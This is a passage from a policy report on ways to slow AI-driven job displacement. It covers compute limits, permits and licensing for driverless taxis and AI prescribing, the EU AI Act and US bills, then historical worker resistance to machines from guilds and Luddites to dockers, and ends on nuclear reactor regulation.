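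Enforcement would also be difficult. Companies track their compute closely, but they could label research as customer service, split into several firms, or pay an outsider to generate training data. The AI Futures Project would put auditors inside the companies and forbid the companies to train on customers' data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

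Lifting a limit risks a sudden jump in AI progress, because chips and algorithms may keep improving while the limit holds companies back. felipecalerof calls this an overhang and argues that a six-month pause could end with faster progress than if nobody had paused. Davidson has the same worry about Plan A, which would restrain algorithms while the number of chips grew. A sudden jump could be worse for workers than steady progress, because many employers might automate at once and displace people faster than they can adjust.

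For job loss, felipecalerof mainly recommends a tax on AI use that rises with the model's capability, and treats research limits as a helpful complement. This assumes that more capable models replace people while weaker ones mostly help them, which felipecalerof admits may not be true. Capability is also hard to measure for tax purposes. And if the tax rose too high, an insurer could avoid it by downloading a model such as Kimi K3 and running it on its own servers.

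## Can permits and licences set the pace?

An insurer that runs a free model on its own servers pays no token tax, but a regulator could still require a permit for how the insurer uses it. Permit rules let officials keep a technology off the market until they approve it, grant approval in stages that start with a few places or customers, and suspend approval when something goes wrong.

Permits and licences directly affect when AI is deployed and how widely. If approval takes two years longer, adoption starts two years later, and a limit on the number of users reduces how far it can spread. If a state allowed 1,000 driverless taxis and each gave 20 rides a day, companies could give no more than 600,000 rides in a 30-day month, however cheap the rides became. Unlike a token tax or a cap on compute, a limit on the number of cars doesn't weaken as AI gets cheaper or more efficient.

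### Driverless taxis in California

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, needs permits from two agencies in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where, how fast and in what weather the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. The dates below come from the California DMV (2021), the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves New Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Service Under Pilot Program* (2022) and its *Resolution TL-19144* (2023).

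| What Waymo could do | From | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | 2014 | |
| Test without a driver | October 2018 | About 4 years |
| Deploy commercially, under DMV rules | September 2021 | 3 years |
| Carry passengers without a driver, free of charge | November 2022 | 14 months |
| Charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco | August 2023 | 9 months |

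The permits caused only part of this nine-year wait, because for much of it the cars were not ready. A comparison with Phoenix gives a better idea of the permits' effect. Arizona requires much less permission, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, about three years before it could charge for one in San Francisco. That gap probably overstates the effect, since Phoenix's wide, dry streets are easier to drive on.

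The Commission took eight months to decide on Waymo's last application. San Francisco's transport agencies had asked it to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. These limits would have directly controlled the pace of deployment. The Commission's staff ruled that the agencies' objections weren't valid grounds for a protest, partly because a protest can't rest on policy objections alone. The commissioners then approved the application by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

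The Commission's four goals for driverless services are passenger safety, access for everyone, better transport for poorer communities and lower emissions. Protecting taxi drivers' jobs is not one of them. A regulator that refused a permit in order to protect those jobs would have a weak legal basis for doing so unless legislators first changed its mandate.

Driverless taxi use in California grew slowly at first. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that the cars carried passengers less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, but nearly five million by September 2025. Donnelly's *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* reports that Waymo gave a million paid rides in the state that month, compared with 25 to 27 million for Uber and Lyft. *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (Curry, 2026) reports that the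 Commission approved a much larger service area in 2026. Waymo still had to build depots and charging sites there. The permits determined how early service could start, and after that the company's own investment mattered more.

New York City had no paid driverless rides in late 2025. Waymo was only testing there, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, and state law required a person behind the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited services elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. Snow and heavy traffic might have delayed Waymo in New York anyway. Still, Waymo could not sell any rides in New York while it was giving a million a month in another state, a much larger difference than any tax or liability rule has produced.

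Suspending a permit works even faster. Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, got permission to charge for driverless rides on the same day Waymo did. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

In November 2026 the DMV used the same power more narrowly. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. Within a week, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets. It also paused freeway rides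 in other states, where the order did not apply (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

### What the wait costs

Keeping driverless cars off the road can lead to more injuries, because human drivers crash too. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research group funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind usually reported to the police than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in reportable crashes was only 35%.

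In Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles driven up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. At these rates, California would have had about 15 more injury crashes in September 2025 if it had kept the cars off the road that month.

That estimate assumes that every driverless mile replaced a human-driven one, although some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Neither comparison includes freeways, so they can't show that the November restriction was a mistake.

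The Commission could not have weighed this downside in 2023. One of its members, John Reynolds, said at the time that it did not yet have the data to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. Most of the data came from letting the cars drive, and Gans found that a regulator learns little by waiting in that situation.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

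In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check only a weekly sample.

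The thresholds count patients, so oversight loosens only as evidence arrives. If the true rate of serious mistakes is p, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

- after 100 patients without a serious mistake, about 3%
- after 500, about 0.6%

A mistake that affected one patient in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed, since it would have only a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. This may be acceptable for acne cream, but a state would need far more patients in each stage before it let AI prescribe heart medicine on the same terms.

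The stages also determine how much work is left for physicians. In the first stage, each new patient needs a physician's decision, so the system saves some time but can't replace the physician. In the last stage, reviewing a fixed number of cases each week would take physicians the same time whether the system treated 50 people a week or 5,000. A state that wanted to slow displacement could extend the first stage or require physicians to check a fixed share of prescriptions. Patients would then pay for reviews that no longer made them much safer, though the service's main attraction is its price, which starts at $4.99 a month.

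Utah has extended this approach to other narrow tasks. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more pilots that began at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans.

### Tasks reserved for people

Some laws go further than a pilot and reserve a task for people indefinitely. The Illinois therapy law of August 2025 bars AI from talking to clients as a therapist or making treatment decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support. A second Illinois law requires community college courses to have a qualified human instructor and bars colleges from using AI as the only source of teaching.

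At least one therapy app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois after the first law passed, so the law did change what companies offered. But it largely leaves alone general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people already use to talk about their problems. Under the college law, one instructor could still teach three times as many students if AI did the marking and answered questions. Nobody has published a good estimate of either law's effect on jobs.

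Bans on self-service petrol pumps offer older but better evidence. New Jersey introduced one in 1949 and Oregon in 1951. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found in 2017 that self-service stations in the United States had employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service ones between 1977 and 1992. The bans therefore probably preserved some jobs, but drivers paid for them through higher petrol prices. Oregon ended its ban in 2023. New Jersey's has lasted more than 75 years, partly because inspectors can easily see who is pumping the petrol.

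Laws that require human review are much harder to check. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, one doctor could review 300,000 claims in 100 hours, whereas at five minutes each the reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 14 doctors. A review law affects employment only if it requires enough time per case, and most of these laws, including California's rule for health insurers, set no minimum time.

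More time wouldn't guarantee better decisions. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to the algorithm, or overrule it in the wrong cases.

Occupational licensing restricts who may do many kinds of professional work. About a fifth of American workers hold a licence, and software can't get one. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have AI tell a defendant through an earpiece what to say in traffic court. It dropped the plan after state bar officials warned that its founder could face prosecution. But licensing rarely stops a lawyer from using AI in the office. A firm can replace its junior staff with software as long as a licensed partner signs the documents.

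Licensing can also make displacement harder to cope with. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers on either side of state borders and found in 2019 that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17–27%. A laid-off office worker who wants to become a dental hygienist has to meet the same requirements that protect existing hygienists. Stricter licensing would slow job losses in licensed occupations but leave fewer openings for everyone else, which lowers adjustment capacity. Anthropic's framework recommends easier entry to licensed work for this reason.

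### The European Union's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act extends the idea of approval before use to many more systems. It lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing, and requires makers to test and document systems for these uses before selling them. The start date for these rules has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

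The EU postponed the rules because it had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. Companies need these standards to avoid guessing, and those that follow an official standard can presume that they meet the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Parliament approved the delay in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to prevent legal uncertainty (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026).

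Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay provided more time but did not fix them. The delay also gives companies another 16 months to sell systems that may never have to comply, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

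Even if fully applied, the Act would slow job displacement very little. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, makers assess their own compliance and don't have to wait for an official to approve the system. The list also usually leaves out software that takes over people's work, though it includes software that employers use to decide whom to dismiss.

### Licensing or banning advanced models

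American bills have mostly targeted AI models rather than particular uses. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill defines an advanced model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the company's 2026 models fell below that threshold, so Anthropic could have sold them without the test.

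The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a year later, goes much further. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee the field. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill's wording would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, it would reduce adoption immediately. If the bill covers only future systems, employers could keep replacing workers with today's models, as they could under a limit on training.

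Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Congress could also weaken the state permits described above by overriding state AI laws.

Licensing AI models would slow job displacement only by delaying when employers get better models. Officials could make the delay long, as American regulators did with nuclear reactors, but it would hold back tools that help workers, such as a diagnostic assistant for nurses, along with tools that replace them, such as an automated receptionist. Once they approved a model, the licence would no longer limit how many workers it replaced.

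### Why office software is harder to license

Driverless taxis suit permits because officials can describe exactly what they are allowing, such as driving in one city at up to 65 miles an hour in light fog. Officials can also see the cars, count the miles and compare the crashes with those of human drivers, and only a few companies apply. Using AI to prescribe acne cream suits permits for most of the same reasons.

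Office software needs almost no permits or licences. About 1.5 million American firms use AI, a quarter of the country's roughly six million employers. If each needed one permit a year, and an official spent two working days on every application, the government would need nearly 14,000 full-time officials. Many firms would need several permits, because the same model can draft letters in one department and process claims in another. Developers also replace their models every few months. The Food and Drug Administration partly solves this problem for medical AI by approving planned changes in advance, but a medical device changes more predictably than a general model.

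It is also unclear what an applicant should have to prove. Permits normally depend on whether a product is safe or works well. Software that processed claims without mistakes would pass easily, but it would also be the most likely to replace claims clerks. To slow job losses, officials would have to refuse permits to some products because they work well.

A government could require a permit for dismissing workers instead of for using the software. In the Netherlands, an employer that wants to dismiss someone for business reasons needs permission from a public agency, the UWV, unless the worker agrees to leave. The agency accepts technological change as a reason but checks whether the employer could move the person to another job. The delay is short because the agency usually decides within weeks. India requires large factories to get government permission for layoffs, and until 2025 the rule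 applied to those with 100 or more workers. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found in 2004 that Indian states with more pro-worker labour laws had lower output and employment in registered manufacturing, though other economists have disputed how they classified the laws. Dismissal permits are aimed at displacement, but like other dismissal laws they don't help people whom a firm never hires.

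Companies can avoid a permit's requirements even when their product is well defined. Tesla carries passengers in California under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, and the state says Tesla isn't operating a driverless service there. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, Tesla therefore avoids the safety reports and quarterly filings that Waymo has to submit. An office software company could relabel its product much more easily, for example by describing a system that decides claims as an assistant for the one remaining clerk.

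### Do permits protect established companies?

Businesses often support permits that keep out their competitors. In 2016, South Carolina's optometrists backed a bill to ban online eye tests. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it because she thought it stifled competition for the benefit of a single industry, but the legislature overrode her. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, critics suspected that AI companies also wanted to keep out competitors. Licensing is harder on start-ups because they can't spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions of dollars in sales, as a large developer can.

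California's driverless permits seem to fit this pattern only in part. Waymo provides all of the state's paid robotaxi rides, and the permits have probably delayed Amazon's Zoox somewhat, since it gives free rides in San Francisco but doesn't yet have permission to charge for them. But Cruise held the same permits as Waymo and lost them after a serious accident, and Tesla has chosen to carry passengers with a human driver. Waymo's lead also comes from many years of testing and a great deal of money, which competitors would need in any state.

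Staged permission can make entry easier if the first stage is small. Nolla could begin in Utah with 100 patients and one type of medicine, without paying for a large trial first. Legislators can also exempt small developers and give every applicant the same published test and a deadline for the decision. A cap on permits is riskier because existing holders profit from the shortage and will fight to keep it. New York City held the number of taxi permits almost constant for decades, and by 2014 one sold for over $1 million.

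Protecting established companies might even slow the displacement of workers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a monopolist automates far less than competing firms do. A robotaxi company without rivals can charge higher fares and expand more slowly, which leaves more passengers for human drivers. But passengers pay for the company's extra profit. A government that wants the slower pace can limit the number of robotaxis and auction permits that last a few years. The public would then collect most of the profit from the shortage, and the government could issue more permits as drivers found other work.

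## When have workers and their allies slowed labour-saving machines?

Craft guilds in many European towns once decided who could practise a trade, and sometimes which machines they could use. A weaver who installed a forbidden loom could lose the right to work. Workers have since tried to slow the spread of labour-saving machines by breaking them, going on strike and bargaining over how employers use them. A few of these efforts kept a machine out of a region for a generation. Others failed, or drove the work to places where nobody resisted.

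### Guilds and the size of the market

In a 2013 paper that they summarised for VoxEU, the economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente argued that guilds could block machines only in markets of middling size. Suppose a machine has a fixed cost F and saves s on each item sold, in a market that buys M items. If workers resist, the employer has to spend a further R to overcome them. The machine is then worth adopting only if

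s × M > F + R

Suppose a loom saves one florin per cloth and costs 1,000 florins to set up, and overcoming the weavers' resistance would cost another 2,000. In a town that buys 800 cloths, the loom would lose money even without resistance, so the weavers have no reason to organise against it. In a town that buys 2,000, the loom would be profitable only if nobody resisted, so a guild can keep it out. In a city that buys 4,000, the employer profits even after paying to overcome resistance.

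In data on 55 Italian cities between the 14th and 19th centuries, guilds were more common in medium-sized cities than in small or large ones. Competition from outside also weakened guilds. In the late 17th century, Lille relaxed its training rules as its cloth-makers faced growing competition from Flemish villages that had no guilds.

Bans were also only partly effective. In 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned the ribbon loom, which let one person weave many ribbons at once, and a later emperor had to renew the ban in 1719. Basel, which lay outside the empire, let its merchants use the loom and became one of Europe's main centres of ribbon-making.

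The Italian data are only indirect evidence, because a city's population is a rough guide to the size of its market and a guild's existence doesn't prove that it blocked anything. Guilds also trained apprentices, and the historian S. R. Epstein argued in 1998 that this helped new techniques spread. But the formula shows why resistance gets harder as machines improve. In the example, a guild can keep the loom out of any market that buys between 1,000 and 3,000 cloths. If the loom saved four florins per cloth instead of one, that range would shrink to 250 to 750.

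### Did machine-breaking work?

The Luddites were English textile workers who attacked machines between 1811 and 1817. They began in the Midlands, where they destroyed about 1,000 of the 25,000 stocking frames, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005). They generally spared machines that they did not see as new or as a threat to jobs. Midlands hosiery workers won higher wages and a halt to production of cheap "cut-up" stockings, but neither lasted long.

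Other machine-breakers achieved longer delays. After attacks in the West Country between 1799 and 1802, employers there waited until after 1815 to bring back the gig mill, which raised the nap on woollen cloth. A 1787 attack in Leicester seems to have kept mechanised spinning out of the town for a generation. But the West Country was already losing its trade to Yorkshire, and after a crowd in Lancashire destroyed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies, he moved to Nottinghamshire.

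The best quantitative evidence comes from the Swing riots of 1830–32, when farm labourers across England burned barns, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from the rest of the plant, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of those known to have threshing machines and 13.6% of the rest. Farmers who feared unrest might have avoided buying machines, which would distort the comparison, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers tended not to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots, but had not had more unrest before 1830. The link between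 machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could find other work.

An earlier draft, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017, as revised in 2019), also found that after the riots, between 1832 and 1853, a parish at an average distance from them adopted 42% more labour-saving farm machines than a parish that had riots. This means that a parish with riots adopted about 30% fewer machines. Horn likewise says that threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in similar numbers for at least a generation.

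This is the clearest case of machine-breaking that worked, but the 42% estimate is less certain than the link between machines and riots. That estimate doesn't use the soil comparison and doesn't appear in the published paper. It relies on newspaper advertisements, and a farmer in a riot area might have chosen not to advertise a threshing machine.

Farmers had unusual reasons to give way. They couldn't move their land, and the Corn Laws limited competition from foreign grain until 1846. Each parish also had to support its own poor, largely through a local tax that farmers paid. A farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine therefore paid part of the cost of supporting them through higher taxes, whereas a modern employer bears little of the cost of displacing workers.

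### Why the British state sided with the owners

For much of the 18th century, protests often led British officials to make employers respect customary ways of working. But Parliament removed old protections for wool workers in 1809 and for apprenticeship in 1814, and passed more than 60 acts against workers' collective action between 1793 and 1820. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808, and the courts hanged more than 30 Luddites.

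Horn argues that the government could be harsh because it increasingly identified its interests with those of large manufacturers and never faced a real threat of revolution. Many small producers and some of the elite tried to keep the old protections but failed, and very few of the workers could vote. Desmet and Parente would add that growing markets had made machines profitable enough for their owners to win the government over.

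In the first months of the French Revolution in 1789, crowds in Normandy destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. In Troyes, rioters killed the mayor, whom they accused of favouring machines. The city's rulers banned mechanised spinning the next day, even though the ban put at least 800 people out of work. Textile firms there quietly dropped their plans to buy English machines.

French workers who succeeded in keeping machines out did not necessarily keep their jobs. In Saint-Étienne, a crowd wrecked the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had brought in machines for making forks and other metal goods. He moved his fork-making to the Vosges, where metalworkers accepted the machines. The trade flourished there and died out around Saint-Étienne. Horn calls his comparison of the two countries provisional, and war and political turmoil also held back French industry. Still, the riots seem to have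 worked best where officials feared the crowd more than they wanted the machines.

### How West Coast dockers sold their work rules

Dockworkers on the American West Coast had a much stronger position than the Luddites. One union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, represented them in every major port and could stop nearly all of the coast's sea trade. By the 1950s it had also won rules that kept more people at work than the job needed. For example, dockworkers could refuse to lift loads above a set weight, and cargo that arrived already stacked often had to be unstacked and restacked.

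In October 1960 the union gave up most of these rules and let employers bring in machines. The employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years, which is roughly $300 million in today's money. Fully registered dockers got three main benefits:

- Employers could not lay them off because of the new methods.
- If machines left them short of work, they would still receive 35 hours' pay a week.
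- Those with 25 years' service got $7,920 on retiring at 65, or could leave at 62 with a monthly payment.

Casual workers and newer recruits did not get these guarantees.

The economist Paul Hartman found in 1969 that employers had saved several times what they paid for the bargain, and that output per hour had risen by about 40% in five years. Most of the early gain came from dropping the old rules and using more forklifts, because containers were still rare. The shipping company Matson had carried its first containers from San Francisco only in 1958. Containers spread quickly in the second half of the 1960s, and by the end of the decade Oakland was among the largest container ports in the world.

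Cargo grew so fast that employers never had to use the pay guarantee, and in 1966 the union divided the unspent money among its members, about $1,200 each. Working hours fell in the long run, even though the ports handled several times as much cargo. Many members came to think they had settled for too little. In 1971 they began a strike that stopped the ports for more than 130 days, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

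The 1960 agreement therefore sped up adoption but slowed displacement. If 4% of a workforce retires each year and employers replace nobody, the workforce shrinks by 18% in five years without any dismissals. The people who lose out are those who would otherwise have been hired, which made the arrangement popular with existing dockers. A similar deal over AI would not help young people looking for their first job.

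New York's dockers fought containers for longer, and in the mid-1960s they too won a guaranteed income, but this didn't keep the work in Manhattan. Employers there hired dockers for 1.4 million days of work in 1963–64 and about 127,000 in 1975–76, according to Marc Levinson's history of the container, *The Box*. Container ships needed more space than Manhattan's piers had, and most of the trade moved across the harbour to New Jersey.

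### The East Coast contract

Dockers on the East and Gulf Coasts have taken a harder line than the West Coast union did in 1960. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas. JPMorgan had estimated that a strike would cost the economy up to $4.5 billion a day. After three days, employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, from $39 an hour to $63. The two sides settled the dispute over automation in January 2025, a month after Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union.

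The contract, which runs until September 2030, bans equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers may install semi-automated cranes, but they have to add a union job for each new one. The East Coast union won the pay rise and kept its right to obstruct machines, a right the West Coast union gave up in 1960 in return for pensions and job security.

The ban may cost shippers little for now. The consultancy McKinsey found in 2018 that automated ports had lower operating costs but were 7–15% less productive than conventional ones. If the technology improves, the ban will cost more, and more cargo may go through Canada or the West Coast. Rerouting most goods bound for the eastern United States would still be expensive, which gives these dockers a power few other workers have.

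### Telephone operators and a slow employer

Automation can also be slow when nobody forbids it. Until the 20th century, operators generally connected American telephone calls by hand. Inventors developed automatic switching in the 1880s. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last manual switchboards only in 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024).

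Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain why AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work of its telephone operators. Operators once made up more than half of its workforce, and almost everything else the company did depended on how they worked. Callers needed new telephones and had to learn to dial, and the company had to change its numbers, directories and billing. AT&T could automate only after it had adapted the machines and the business to each other.

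At first, automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets. A town with 100 telephones has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while a city with 10,000 has about 50 million, so connecting calls by hand became much harder as a network grew. AT&T extended automatic switching to smaller places as the technology improved and those places grew. Weak competition probably gave the company more time to make the change. An independent firm opened an automatic exchange in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892, which was 27 years before AT&T opened one in Norfolk.

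In April 1919, telephone operators struck across New England, shut down most of the region's telephone service for six days and won a pay rise. But higher wages also give a company more reason to automate, and AT&T began to install dial telephones the same year. There is no sign that operators' resistance is why the switch to dial took six decades.

The slow national pace did not protect the women who held these jobs, because a city's exchange usually switched from operators to machines overnight. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the different dates of these switches to measure their effect on young women. Women who reached working age after a switch were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been, because clerical and service work grew. But ten years after a switch, the women who had been working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paid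 work or to have no job.

Even if a policy slows AI adoption across a whole country, local workers may have to compete with many others for new jobs if each city or large employer still automates all at once. Spreading each employer's job cuts over several years could help these workers more than delaying when the average employer automates. The operators were also mostly young women in a job with high turnover, so older office workers with more specialised skills might find the same change harder.

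### Lobbying in 23 countries

Stories about single trades can't show how often resistance succeeds. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) looked for its effects in data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial economies over two centuries. No lobbying records go back that far, so they inferred lobbying from a comparison.

Lobbying should matter most when a new technology is only moderately better than the old one. If it is vastly better, customers will switch despite government obstacles. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and no courier company could have held it back for long. The telephone was a smaller improvement on the telegraph than the telegraph was on couriers. Lobbying should also be easier where the government is military or undemocratic, courts are weak, or legislators are freer to pass the rules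 they like. If lobbying slows technology, these conditions should hold back telephones more than telegraphs.

The data fit this prediction, and two of the paper's examples show how it could happen. In 19th-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic obstructed the railways. China had 829 kilometres of track by 1899, which Spain had reached 45 years earlier. Under Japan's military government in the 1930s, local telephone manufacturers obtained limits on foreign competitors, and Japan fell behind France in telephones per person.

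The comparison rules out many other explanations, such as a country's general poverty, because these should slow both kinds of technology. Some of the measurements are crude, though. The paper applies ratings of court effectiveness based on data for 1980–83 to much earlier periods. It also studies companies that sold the old technology, not their workers. Companies and workers often want the same thing, as when taxi owners and drivers both oppose robotaxis, but their interests conflict when an insurer buys AI to replace its clerks.

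### What the successful cases had in common

Four conditions recur in these cases, though only the dockers clearly had all of them.

| Workers | Organised? | Could they stop the trade? | Outside competition | Share of the gains | Effect on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilds in mid-sized towns | Yes | Yes, by controlling who could work | Weak | Little | Often long delays |
| Midlands Luddites | In secret | No | Strong | Brief wage gains | Little delay |
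| Swing rioters | Loosely | For a few months | Weak | Some wage rises | Perhaps a generation's delay |
| West Coast dockers, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Weak | Pensions and job security | Faster adoption, no layoffs |
| East Coast dockers, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Fairly weak | 62% pay rise | Full automation banned until 2030 |

Weak outside competition seems to matter most, because organised workers can still lose if customers can buy elsewhere. American iron-ore miners had strong unions, but they gave up many of their work rules in the 1980s when Brazilian ore began to take their market. Productivity then rose sharply.

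Unlike the other three conditions, a share of the gains gives workers a reason to accept the machine, so it tends to shorten the delay. This may be the most useful precedent for a government that mainly wants to prevent hardship. Employers in 1960 could afford to pay because the new methods saved them far more than $29 million, and the union could force them to because it had the power to close the ports.

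Most office workers exposed to AI have much less bargaining power. Few belong to a union, and if a firm's claims clerks strike, it can send their work to a contractor or use more software. The formula for guilds and the cross-country data also suggest that resistance fails against a technology that is far cheaper than what it replaces. Licensed professionals are better placed to resist, because the law requires their signature before work can proceed.

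### How memorable cases can mislead

People tend to pick dramatic cases from history. Schneider and Vipond (2023) warn in *The Past and Future of Work* that a few familiar anecdotes about past technologies narrow people's view of what automation could do. Resistance looks hopeless judging by the Luddites, who are famous partly because the government crushed them, and easy judging by the dockers, who are famous partly because they won so much.

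Better data only partly solve the problem of selective evidence. Caprettini and Voth included every parish for which they had data, and 86% of these had no riot, but the unrest they studied was the largest wave in English history. Comin and Hobijn chose 20 major technologies, all of which eventually spread. Such a list would omit any machine that workers stopped for good, which may make resistance look weaker than it was.

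Schneider and Vipond argue that the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, may be the only precedent for very widespread displacement of workers. If so, the telephone operators are a reassuring but poor comparison for displacement on that scale, because the rest of the economy could absorb young women who would once have worked a switchboard.

Quiet delays are the hardest to count, because an employer who put off buying a machine for five years in case the staff went on strike probably left no record of it. Oakland's container cranes and the frames broken in Nottingham, by contrast, are well documented.

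## When have governments slowed technologies they judged dangerous?

Guilds and dockers could delay a machine only while they controlled the trade it affected. Governments have more power, and have often used it against technologies they thought might injure people. Rules and public opposition helped keep American utilities from starting new nuclear reactors for about 35 years. Britain held self-propelled road vehicles to walking pace for 31 years, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years. All three technologies kept spreading in other countries.

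### How American reactor orders stopped

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms for heat, which produces steam to drive a turbine. The fuel is cheap, but building the plant accounts for 60–80% of the cost of its electricity, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), so construction delays are very expensive.

American utilities ordered 131 reactors before 1972. The figures for later years come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the US government's Energy Information Administration.

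| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |

Opposition to nuclear power began locally. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes how protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and how their campaign grew into national organisations. The site was close to the San Andreas fault, and nobody had previously considered earthquakes when designing nuclear plants. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until the federal government had settled what to do with the waste.

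Licensing became stricter at the same time. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a court required regulators to review each plant's environmental effects, which changed the rules for 88 reactors already in the pipeline. The number of official guides on designing and building plants rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New rules often applied to half-built plants, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

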